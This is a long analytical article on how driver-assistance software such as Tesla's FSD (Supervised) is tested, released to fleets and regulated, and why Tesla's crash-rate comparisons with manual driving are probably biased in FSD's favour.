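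The system has to behave correctly in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests, and the manufacturer supplies the evidence for that figure. The authority normally watches two runs and allows a third if one fails. If a car succeeds in a share *q* of runs, it passes this check with probability

q² × (3 − 2q)

A car that succeeds on 90 percent of runs has a 97 percent chance of passing the test, but one that succeeds on only half of them still has a 50 percent chance. The runs are a spot check on the manufacturer's data, and the authority may ask for more.

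The authority chooses the route for the public-road test, and the test must include difficult conditions and different times of day. UNECE sets no minimum mileage, so the test may be far too short to reveal rare errors.

The in-service pillar requires manufacturers to report serious crashes promptly, and to report each year on distances driven, detected failures and cases in which the car had to stop because the driver didn't respond. Manufacturers don't have to report drivers' corrections. Unless the authority had negotiated additional data, a car could regularly fail to stop for red lights without this appearing in the reports, as long as its drivers always braked in time.

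### Testing a network that learns the whole task

In a modular system, separate software detects objects, predicts their movement, plans a path and controls the car. Engineers can run the detector on 10,000 pictures of stop signs and count the misses. An end-to-end network learns to turn camera images directly into driving commands, and may have no output that corresponds to "stop sign". Engineers can see whether the car stops, but if it doesn't, they may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the sign or detected it but didn't respond correctly. Some end-to-end networks also produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, which give engineers some ability to check detection separately.

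Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that modular software is easier to debug and lets engineers replace one part at a time. They favour end-to-end learning because engineers can't write a rule for every rare situation, whereas a network trained on a large fleet's driving may cope with situations nobody programmed. This is a serious argument, since good separate parts don't guarantee good driving. But it concerns how well the car drives, and a company also has to measure that before release.

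Retraining makes testing harder. Engineers can correct a modular planner without changing the detector, but retraining an end-to-end network can change its behaviour anywhere. The new version may fail at something the old one did correctly, which is called a *regression*. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one fails 50. The new version may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 30, so a driver who had learned the old version's weaknesses now faces 30 new ones. Engineers should therefore rerun the whole scenario library after each retraining and examine every new failure, not just the total.

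Tests that use a scenario library can find only the regressions that its scenarios cover. If a situation arises once in a million miles and the library comes from 200,000 miles of driving, there is an 82 percent chance that the library doesn't include it. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers adding synthetic scenes and replaying new versions against fleet data in shadow mode before release. Both methods extend coverage, although Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that unrealistic simulation can limit the gains.

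A company can also keep some protection outside the network. UNECE requires every approved car to have emergency braking, and the assistance system must not suppress it while driving. Engineers can test the emergency brake separately and keep it unchanged when they retrain the network.

### Professional test drivers

Companies need trained drivers to test unfinished software on public roads. These drivers know the car makes mistakes, often know which mistakes to expect, and are in the car only to supervise it. Some also intervene early as a precaution. In Witt and colleagues' study, BMW's driving instructors trained the safety drivers to control violent manoeuvres from the passenger seat. Some participants, by contrast, believed the system was responsible for the driving.

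A poor product can therefore have a good record with test drivers. Suppose a car has a critical failure once every 5,000 miles on average, and a company tests it for a million miles. If the test drivers miss one failure in 1,000 and every missed failure causes a crash, the chance of finishing without a crash is 82 percent. If customers miss one in 50, they will have about four crashes over the same distance in the same car.

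Professional drivers are the right people to find the system's errors, and their interventions are useful evidence of how often it fails. To measure how well customers will supervise the system, a company has to test people like them. UNECE's track tests do not measure this, because the testers must let the car steer without correction and the regulation's physical tests include no trial with a sample of ordinary drivers. A manufacturer can submit such a trial with its documents, and an authority that doubts a controllability claim, as the Dutch authority might have when it reviewed Tesla's system, would have good reason to ask for one.

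## Releasing software to a fleet and learning from it

Testing before release would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million miles, but Tesla's customers would encounter it two or three times a day. Manufacturers therefore have to keep testing after release. In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small group, checks the results, then either enlarges the group or withdraws the version.

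### Version 15, from Robotaxis to customers

A company's first test drivers are usually its employees, who can describe faults in detail and will stop when told to. Tesla could also use its Robotaxi ride-hailing cars, in which it tested version 15 for months before customers received it, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Teslarati reports that Kimbal Musk, a Tesla board member, said the fleet had 700 cars in Austin and about 1,000 in Dallas. Months of driving in two Texas cities can show a lot about how the software drives there, but little about how it handles snow and nothing about how owners supervise it.

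On 21 November 2026 Tesla sent the first v15 builds to members of its Early Access Program, customers who get new versions first, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Earlier that day, before the first wave could have produced any results, Elon Musk had said that the wide release would come in December. Tesla can still postpone the release, and techAU expected it to wait for confirmation that there were no problems, but Tesla has not said publicly what would count as a problem.

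A careful manufacturer would decide that in advance, with criteria such as these.

| Expansion | What would justify it | What should halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees to first customers | Engineers have explained every new failure in the scenario library, and critical interventions are rarer than before on the same routes | A new kind of error that a trained driver barely corrected |
| First customers to a larger group | Critical interventions are rarer on every type of road, and drivers watch the road as much as before | Several similar errors at one kind of junction, or a serious crash that the old version would probably have avoided |
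| Larger group to everyone | Major collisions are no more frequent than in similar cars with the old version | A rise in any serious crash type beyond a limit set beforehand, or crash data that arrive late |

To halt a release, the company must also be able to reinstall the old version quickly, because retraining takes time and can cause regressions.

The choice of early users affects what the company can learn. Early Access members are enthusiasts, who may supervise better than other owners or tolerate more problems. A fairer method would be to randomly assign willing owners to get the new version or keep the old one for a few weeks. Both groups would then drive in the same season and on similar roads. This would give the company a controlled trial, and the main drawback would be that some owners get the update later.

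### How many miles it takes to detect a doubling

Tesla Mag, a French news site, recorded Tesla's published figures on 27 October 2026. Customers had driven 16.7 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) since its launch, more than 6.6 billion of them in cities. In the latest twelve months, North American customers drove 9.48 billion miles, or about 26 million a day, and had 1,579 major collisions, one every 6 million miles. Teslarati gives 1.74 million active subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier; Tesla's count includes people who bought the software outright and excludes free trials. That works out to roughly 20 miles a day per subscription.

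Suppose that one major collision in ten is of a particular type, such as hitting a stopped vehicle. That type then occurs once in 60 million miles. A new version doubles the rate to once in 30 million. If *m* is the number of crashes expected over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

Over 540 million miles, the old version would average 9 such crashes and the new one 18. The company sets its alarm at 15 crashes. By the formula, a version no worse than the old one would reach 15 by chance about 4 percent of the time, and the worse version would reach it 79 percent of the time. Detecting a doubling of *all* major collisions with the same reliability takes 54 million miles, a tenth of the distance.

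| Cars with the new version | Miles per day | Time to detect a doubling of the rare type | Time to detect a doubling of all major collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 7.4 years | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 9 months | 27 days |
| All in North America | 26 million | 21 days | 2 days |

A first wave of 10,000 cars therefore cannot show within a month that rare crashes are no more frequent with the new version. A larger wave reveals the doubling sooner, but the alarm still requires nine extra crashes on average. These take seven years to accumulate among 10,000 cars and three weeks across the whole fleet.

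A small wave limits the damage while engineers work out what went wrong. If they need two weeks to confirm the fault and withdraw the software, the whole fleet will have about six extra crashes in that time, while a wave of ten thousand cars would very probably have none.

Interventions give a much earlier warning than crashes. Roth estimates that version 14 has one critical intervention per 1,950 miles. At that rate, 10,000 cars would have nine in about two hours. If the rate doubled, the increase would show up the same day, provided drivers noticed the errors. But if the new version swerves too suddenly for anyone to react, the first sign may be a crash.

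The calculation also assumes that the company chose one type of crash beforehand and knows its old rate exactly. A company that watches 20 types, each with a 4 percent chance of a false alarm, will get at least one false alarm more than half the time. Engineers also should not wait for 15 crashes if one good recording reveals a repeatable fault. They can replay the recording with the old version, and if the old version brakes in time, that is enough reason to halt the release.

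### From a recording to a retrained network

When a driver brakes hard for a half-hidden stop sign that the car has missed, the manufacturer can learn from the mistake. The car continually records video and sensor data in temporary memory, and overwrites the data within seconds unless a *trigger* saves it. A trigger is a rule such as "save the clip if the driver brakes hard while the automation is on". Other triggers can be an airbag deployment, a sharp turn of the steering wheel or the driver switching the system off.

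The car then uploads the clip, often once it has Wi-Fi. The fleet records too much video to upload all of it. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 26 million miles a day amounts to nearly 900,000 hours of driving, filmed by several cameras at once. The triggers therefore determine most of what the company can learn.

Engineers discard duplicates and pick out clips that show the same kind of error. If they have only a few clips of half-hidden signs, they can send the fleet a new trigger to collect more. They also need examples of good driving. A network that learns by imitation should not learn to brake at the last moment, so the best clips for retraining may come from drivers who slowed smoothly for the same sign.

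After retraining, engineers replay the original clips to see whether the new version stops, and rerun the scenario library to check for regressions. They can then put the new version into customers' cars in *shadow mode*, where it receives the camera images and decides what it would do while the driver or the old version controls the car. If the driver stops at a sign and the shadow version would have kept going, the car saves a clip.

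Shadow mode is an excellent way to find mistakes before release because it exposes nobody to the new version's driving errors. But many disagreements are harmless, and in some the driver is wrong. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened after the first real disagreement. If the shadow version would have changed lanes and the car did not, the cameras never record the traffic the shadow version would have met in the other lane. Drivers don't see what the shadow version would have done, so nobody learns how well they would have supervised it. Running the shadow version also takes spare computing power, which the car may not have if the new network is large. techAU reports that Musk has said version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as its predecessor.

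### What interventions record and what leaves no trace

Volunteers on the tracker reported one critical intervention every 1,950 miles with version 14. If the same rate held for all customers, North American drivers would make about 13,000 critical interventions a day. Each recording would show when and where a driver disagreed strongly with the car, but not which of them was right.

| What happened | What the car records |
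|---|---|
| The driver corrected a real error | Braking, steering or a switch-off, with the scene before it |
| The driver corrected a car that was about to act correctly | The same |
| The driver missed an error and the car crashed | The crash, if the car can detect and transmit it |
| The driver missed an error and nothing happened | Usually nothing |

Some corrections express a preference and have nothing to do with safety. Version 15 slows down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator. According to the release notes that Teslarati published, if a driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car learns not to slow there again. A company that used every press of the accelerator as an example of good driving would train its cars to speed.

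The most troublesome errors are those that neither the car nor the driver notices. If the car runs a half-hidden stop sign at an empty junction while the driver is reading a message, nothing triggers an upload. The company can look for such cases by uploading random stretches of ordinary driving, checking whether cars slowed at every stop sign on a map, or having a larger neural network review old clips. Each of these methods takes more resources than waiting for drivers to press the brake.

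When inattentive drivers stop catching a certain kind of error, the company receives fewer clips of it, so the training data contain fewer examples for correcting it.

### Miles for training and miles for proof

Selecting a fleet's most interesting moments produces good training data but a badly biased sample of its driving. One clip of a lorry lying on its side may be more useful for training than a million miles of empty highway. But the clip is weak evidence about safety without the number of miles driven and the number of similar lorries that the cars handled correctly, and the million uneventful miles count in full towards that evidence.

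Engineers also have to keep training clips separate from test clips. If they train and test the network on the same 1,000 clips of half-hidden signs, it may pass only because it has learned those particular signs. If they instead train on 800 and the new version passes a test on the other 200 without a miss, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5 percent of such signs, provided the clips are typical. That is useful evidence about signs, but it doesn't measure how often the car crashes.

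Tesla's 16.7 billion miles all predate version 15, so they are almost no evidence of its safety. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much those miles contributed to its training. According to the release notes, Tesla trained the vision encoder behind its 25-fold claim on millions of internet videos. Tesla mentions fleet data in the notes in connection with choosing routes.

### What manufacturers must report in the United States

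A manufacturer sees its fleet's data before the regulator, which receives what it requires the manufacturer to report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, covers a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also have killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, deployed an airbag in any of the vehicles, or involved a collision with a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Towing alone triggers a report only for systems at Level 3 and above.

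The manufacturer must report the crash within five calendar days of hearing about it, even if the only source is an unverified press report or a lawsuit. It must send an update the following month if it learns anything materially new. The fine can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report that is 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it estimates that 43 manufacturers will file about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year. It declined to add mileage to the reports, or near misses, which would increase the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can demand mileage when it investigates a particular company. This is reasonable for finding defects,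 but the routine reports omit the interventions that would show trouble earliest and the distances needed to calculate a crash rate.

Manufacturers don't report some crashes to NHTSA because they don't know about them. Owners of Level 2 cars are mostly private individuals, and as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, a company whose cars send little data may learn of a crash only if the owner calls and mentions the automation. The NTSB therefore wants new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically.

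Crash reports from connected cars can still arrive late. In August 2025, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was looking into Tesla reports filed "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla the next month, states that the agency had found numerous such reports and had opened an audit. If Tesla's own engineers also lacked the data during those months, any rule for halting a staged release based on crash counts would have failed too.

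### Redactions

NHTSA receives the reports in full and publishes them, but lets manufacturers claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Because Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, the public can read the narrative in only a small minority of cases.

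Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how redacted crash reports can leave the cause unclear. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Tesla Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and give a speed of zero, but the redactions hide whether it was Autopilot or FSD (Supervised). TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or that the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep and the cars stopped because nobody responded. Braking for a nonexistent obstacle would be a driving error, while stopping for an unresponsive driver would be the intended response and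 would raise the question of whether it is safe to stop in a freeway lane. An informative narrative might show which happened.

Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in keeping technical details from competitors, and when a company properly claims that a field is confidential, NHTSA keeps it secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim. But NHTSA also tells companies to claim confidentiality only for specific information that qualifies. It seems unlikely that nearly every narrative would qualify at one company and almost none at four others.

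### In-service reporting under UN Regulation 171

UNECE asks for less detail about some crashes than NHTSA does, but it does ask for mileage.

| | American order | UN Regulation 171, original text |
|---|---|---|
| System on within | 30 seconds before the crash | 5 seconds before the crash |
| Crashes covered | Death, hospital treatment, airbag, or hitting a vulnerable road user | Injury needing medical assistance, or deployment of an airbag or similar device |
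| Deadline | 5 calendar days after notice | As soon as practical |
| Distance driven | Not required | At least once a year |
| Recipient | NHTSA, which publishes a redacted version | The approval authority |

If a driver switches the system off ten seconds before a crash, the manufacturer may have to report the crash in the United States but not under the UN rule. However, the UN rule requires the manufacturer to investigate whether the system contributed to each reported crash and, if the system probably did, to tell the authority what it plans to change. When a remedy is necessary, the authority must inform its counterparts in other countries.

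The yearly report must also distinguish the periods before and after any significant change to the system. An authority could therefore compare the crash rates of two software versions, which nobody can do with the American reports alone. Outsiders cannot check the comparison, because the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the data. The rules may become stricter. UNECE's 2025 documents include a German and British proposal to change the performance reports and one from the European Commission's research centre to report manoeuvres the car starts while the driver is inattentive.

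### The people who did not agree to take part

Critics object that when an owner chooses to try version 15, the new software exposes nearby cyclists to a risk they did not agree to. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla using driver assistance had crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) appeared a month later. The objection does not depend on proof that the system caused these deaths. In medicine, researchers normally need people's consent before exposing them to an experimental risk, and critics see no reason to exempt car companies.

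A good answer to the demand for individual consent to new driving software is that nobody consents to learner drivers either. People who use the roads accept the risks that the law allows, and a rule that required every pedestrian's agreement would ban all cars. But a learner's mistakes affect one car, whereas a faulty update can put the same mistake into more than a million cars, and in the United States the manufacturer alone decides when to send it. The comparison supports something like a driving test for new software, with rules that the public has had some say in.

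Manufacturers also reply that supervised use is already safer than ordinary driving. Tesla's figures show fewer major collisions per mile, but crash-rate comparisons are needed to judge whether the software is the reason. Even if it is, the figures describe earlier versions, and they may leave out many of the people outside the car, who never agreed to take part. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla counts a collision if an airbag or similar restraint deploys or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. A 1,900-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour slows by only about 2 kilometres per hour, so it could kill the pedestrian without the crash appearing in Tesla's figures if no restraint deployed.

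NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but researchers can't divide them by Tesla's published mileage to get a crash rate. The mileage covers only FSD (Supervised), and Tesla redacts the field that would distinguish FSD (Supervised) crashes from Autopilot crashes. Tesla could largely answer the objection by releasing that field.

The last reply is that delay leads to deaths. That is true if the new version is safer, but customers who wait for version 15 keep using version 14, so the harm from delay is only the difference between the two. At Tesla's published rate, North American customers have about 132 major collisions a month with the system on. If version 15 halved that number, a month's delay would result in 66 more collisions. If it doubled the number and Tesla took half a month to notice and withdraw it, releasing it to everyone at once would also result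 in 66 more. On these assumptions, a fast release is justified only if version 15 is more likely to halve collisions than to double them. Good testing before release may well make that more likely. A company with test results that show this can publish them, and people who share the road with its cars have a fair claim to see them before the update arrives.

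## Reading crash-rate comparisons

Tesla's customers have driven enough miles with FSD (Supervised) to calculate a precise crash rate, but that rate means little without a fair comparison. Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers twelve months in North America and counts every collision, regardless of fault. Tesla Mag recorded the distances driven.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
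|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) on | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Pre-2014 Tesla driven by hand, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average American vehicle (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Tesla concludes from these figures that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions and seven times fewer minor ones than the average American vehicle. Off highways, it says they have six times fewer collisions.

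### Nine is about three times three

The ninefold advantage is the product of two smaller ones:

6,006,200 / 660,164 ≈ 9.1 ≈ 3.1 × 3.0

The 3.1 figure compares Teslas driven by hand, with FSD off, with the average American vehicle. The 3.0 figure compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven by hand, so it is the only one of the two that could measure an effect of FSD.

Teslas with active safety features go 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but that ratio combines several effects. Pre-2014 Teslas go 1.3 times as far as the average vehicle, and Teslas with active safety features go 2.4 times as far as the pre-2014 ones. Emergency braking probably explains part of the 2.4, but Tesla's cars and customers also changed in other ways after 2014.

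Chance has little effect on the FSD rate, which is based on 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles. If crashes occur independently, the standard error of the count is its square root, about 40, so the 95 percent margin is about 78 crashes, or 5 percent. If Tesla's count is correct, FSD therefore averages one major collision every 5.7 to 6.3 million miles. A hundred times as many miles of the same kind would shrink the margin to half a percent, but if drivers use FSD mostly on easy roads, the comparison would still be misleading.

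### Airbags and tow trucks

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had based that claim on a comparison of two different kinds of crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own cars, but for other cars it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to deploy an airbag.

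Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. The advantage fell from ten times to about three. Two other researchers checked his calculations. Benedetti warned that the result does not show that FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because other biases remain. The tenfold figure also included Autopilot, which people used mostly on highways. Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison in November 2025 and then claimed a sevenfold advantage.

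The October 2026 edition almost certainly still bases its US average on tow-away crashes. The version of Tesla's method online in March 2026 divided the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes covered by the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal sample of tow-away crashes. Electrek reported that an earlier 2026 edition gave a US average of about 660,000 miles, and October's figure is 660,164. A switch to airbag crashes would have changed the average a great deal.

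Dividing October's ninefold advantage by Benedetti's correction reduces it to about threefold, but the correction may be too large. It would also put the average American vehicle at roughly two million miles per crash, about the same as a modern Tesla driven by hand and more than twice as far as a pre-2014 Tesla. Old Teslas are unlikely to crash that much more than other cars of their age. More likely, Tesla's count is broader than the federal one, since it includes crashes that trigger restraints other than airbags and crashes that nobody reported to the police. The advantage over the average vehicle is therefore probably between threefold and ninefold, before any correction for roads, cars or drivers.

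None of this affects the comparison between FSD and Teslas driven by hand, because Tesla counts both the same way. But it does affect Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, which is over 80 percent of American road deaths in 2024. Researchers told Reuters that the number was meaningless because Tesla assumes that a Tesla using FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles. Tesla also assumes that FSD would reduce deaths by as much as it appears to reduce airbag crashes, but publishes no death rate for FSD.

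### Easier roads

Highways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and people use FSD more on highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence supporting its application for European approval, gives enough data to correct for this. It covers North American customers from January to October 2025, and its FSD figures come only from cars with Hardware 4, the newer computer.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Miles per major collision, FSD | Miles per major collision, manual | Ratio |
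|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 8.5 million | 4.7 million | 1.8 |
| Main roads | 11% | 10% | 6.9 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

The ratio for all roads is higher than the ratio for every road type except main roads, which accounted for only about a tenth of the miles. If the drivers using FSD had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, they would have had 753 major collisions. They had 382, so adjusting for road type lowers the advantage from 2.5 to 2.0. The same proportional reduction would lower October's threefold advantage to 2.3.

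The dashboard defines highways as limited-access roads. The public report of November 2025 defined them less clearly, and Koopman objected that Tesla might be comparing FSD on interstates with manual driving on ordinary state routes. He cited Pennsylvania data in which such routes had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's toll motorway.

### Easier miles on the same road

Drivers also choose when to use the system. They may switch it off in heavy rain, at roadworks or in a confusing merge, and those miles count as manual driving. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

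This choice could produce a large apparent benefit even if FSD had no effect on safety. Suppose that a fifth of the manual miles on highways are difficult and have five times the normal crash rate, and that drivers never use FSD on such miles. The manual crash rate would be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

times the FSD rate, which is the ratio in the table. Real drivers are less consistent than that, so selection probably does not explain the whole difference. Nobody outside Tesla can say how much it explains.

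Tesla acknowledges in the dashboard that it cannot adjust its fleet data for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and it asks readers to treat the results "not as causal estimates". Its public claims do not include this warning. For example, Musk showed shareholders a chart with the claim "85% less crashes".

The five-second rule also favours FSD. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from a car heading into trouble and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticise this window for being much shorter than the agency's 30 seconds (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A longer window would also capture more crashes unrelated to FSD. The rule's effect on the comparison is probably modest.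 If it hid another tenth of FSD's crashes, the threefold advantage would fall to 2.7. To erase the advantage, it would have to hide about 3,100 major collisions, twice as many as Tesla attributes to FSD.

### Newer cars, different drivers and missing crashes

Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Newer cars of most makes have emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so much of Teslas' advantage over the average vehicle would appear in any comparison of new cars with old ones. Age may also slightly favour FSD in the comparison with manually driven Teslas, because every FSD car in the 2025 data has the newer computer, while the manual group includes older models.

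Koopman suggests that the drivers may differ too, because owners who pay for FSD may be older, richer and more careful, and may live where the roads are better. In the November 2025 report, pre-2014 Teslas had none of the active safety features, yet away from highways they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the average vehicle. Careful owners could explain that gap, but so could a difference in how crashes get into the two datasets.

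Some of the worst crashes may be missing from crash counts because a violent impact can destroy the equipment that would report it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

| Source of bias | FSD against the average vehicle | FSD against manual Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Tow-away crashes in the benchmark | Favours FSD, perhaps by up to three times | No effect |
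| More highway driving | Favours FSD | Favours FSD: 2.5 becomes 2.0 in the 2025 data |
| Easier traffic and weather | Favours FSD | Favours FSD, by an unknown amount |
| Newer cars | Favours FSD | Probably favours FSD slightly |
| Different drivers | Probably favours FSD | Probably favours FSD |
| Five-second rule | Favours FSD | Favours FSD |
| Crashes that destroy the transmitter | Favours FSD | Largely cancels out |

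Almost everything in the table biases the comparison in FSD's favour, so the true effect is probably smaller than threefold and could be zero. Koopman says that a fair comparison might even show FSD to be more dangerous. The data do not rule this out, but it would require a strong selection effect on every type of road.

Comparing FSD with its own earlier record avoids some of these problems. According to Tesla, FSD's rate of major collisions on busier town streets fell by 43 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. This is decent evidence of improvement, although FSD mileage more than quadrupled and the new users may have driven differently. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17 percent, well within the range expected from chance. The overall distance between major collisions has since increased from 5.3 million miles, which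 Drive Tesla Canada reported early in 2026 based on 830 major collisions, to October's figure of 6.0 million.

### Tesla's European evidence

When Tesla applied for approval in Europe, it had no customers there using FSD. The dashboard therefore relies on data from North American crashes and from European test drives by Tesla's own trained drivers.

Those drivers covered 993,940 miles with FSD on and had no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. European customers driving Teslas by hand have a major collision about every 3.5 million miles. At these customers' rates for each type of road, the expected number of collisions in the test would have been about a quarter, so they would have had a 78 percent chance of driving the same miles without one. With 95 percent confidence, the result rules out only rates worse than one collision per 332,000 miles. Tesla's trained drivers also drove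 nearly two million miles by hand to collect training data, again without a collision.

Because there were so few crashes to count, Tesla used *surrogate measures*, events that are more common than crashes and are supposed to accompany them. The European figures for horn use and hard braking come from just under 249,000 miles of FSD driving.

| Events per 1,000 miles, European roads other than highways | FSD, Tesla's drivers | Manual, customers |
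|---|---|---|
| Using the horn | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or more | 4.9 | 15.6 |

Horn use is a poor measure of calm driving here, because only a person can sound the horn and Tesla trained these drivers to use the system with as little human input as possible. Tesla acknowledges that the horn needs a driver but still treats the low figure as a sign of calmer driving.

Hard braking is more informative, since it often means that a driver noticed a hazard late. But that link comes from studies of human drivers, and software that fails to detect a red light doesn't brake for it. Counts of automatic emergency braking have a similar weakness, because no activation is recorded if the emergency brake and FSD both miss an object. Even by this measure, FSD showed no advantage on local access roads. It had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, a slightly higher rate than that of customers driving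 by hand.

The fixed-route tests are the most revealing part of the dashboard. Tesla's drivers repeated difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, and counted a failure whenever they had to intervene for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests, but a drive through a city includes many tests, so the drivers still had to intervene often. They intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights and 191 of 2,707 stop signs. The routes add up to about 14,000 miles, or one traffic-light failure roughly every 17 miles. Tesla chose hard routes, and many of these failures may have been harmless.

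Tesla also compared North American FSD customers with Europeans driving Teslas by hand. On highways, the two groups had nearly identical rates of major collisions. The FSD rate looks 45 percent better than manual driving in North America, but it is no better than manual driving in Europe, where roads are safer. On main roads, FSD still had a 43 percent advantage over the European drivers.

In June 2026, researchers said that Tesla had overstated the system's safety in its Dutch application. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, denied that Tesla had misled it. RDW said it had relied only partly on Tesla's data and had run its own tests. It added that about 40,000 Teslas had driven roughly 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without significant incidents.

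RDW's own testing is good evidence that it did not simply believe Tesla. According to the dashboard, RDW also took part in a months-long audit of the crash data. An audit can confirm that Tesla counted its crashes correctly, but not that drivers used FSD in typical conditions. The 24 million kilometres are more useful than Tesla's test drives. At the European rate for manual driving, there would be about four major collisions over that distance, so having none would be encouraging. But RDW's statement, as NL Times reports it, does not define a significant incident or give the number of those kilometres driven with the system on.

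### What insurance records can detect

IIHS says there is "no evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer. It considers these systems a convenience and warns that they can make it easier for a driver's attention to wander.

Insurance claims avoid several of the problems in Tesla's data. An owner who wants a repair files a claim whether or not the car transmitted any data, and regardless of whether the driver or the system was in control five seconds before the crash. An analyst can compare cars of the same model and year with and without the feature. But insurers usually know which features a car has, not when the driver used them, so claims from manual driving hide most of the effect.

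Suppose drivers use a highway system for 20 percent of their miles, and those miles would produce 10 percent of their claims without it. If the system halves crashes while it is on, total claims fall by 5 percent. An analyst would need about 6,000 claims in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. A finding of "no evidence" of a benefit is therefore compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or modest harm. It is harder to reconcile with a system that prevents most crashes and that people use most of the time.

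Koopman cites Teslas' unremarkable insurance records for injury and medical claims as a reason to doubt the company's figures. These records are some evidence against the claim that Teslas are exceptionally safe cars, but almost none against the claim that FSD reduces collisions. FSD accounted for about 7 percent of the miles in the 2025 data, so even if it had halved major collisions on every type of road, Tesla's total would have been only about 3 percent lower, too small a difference to see in the average record of a whole brand.

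Koopman reports General Motors' claim that Super Cruise drivers covered 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash. At the highway rate for Tesla's FSD, that distance would include about 82 major collisions, regardless of fault. The two figures can't be compared because General Motors' excludes crashes that were someone else's fault.

### A comparison that would settle more

Waymo's method is a good starting point. According to Reuters, the company compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods, uses the same crash outcome for both, and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla could do much of this by releasing crash and mileage data broken down by road, hour, weather, model year and region, with crashes counted using both a five-second and a 30-second window. Two senators asked NHTSA to require every manufacturer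 to report mileage, road types, operating conditions and the methods behind its public safety claims.

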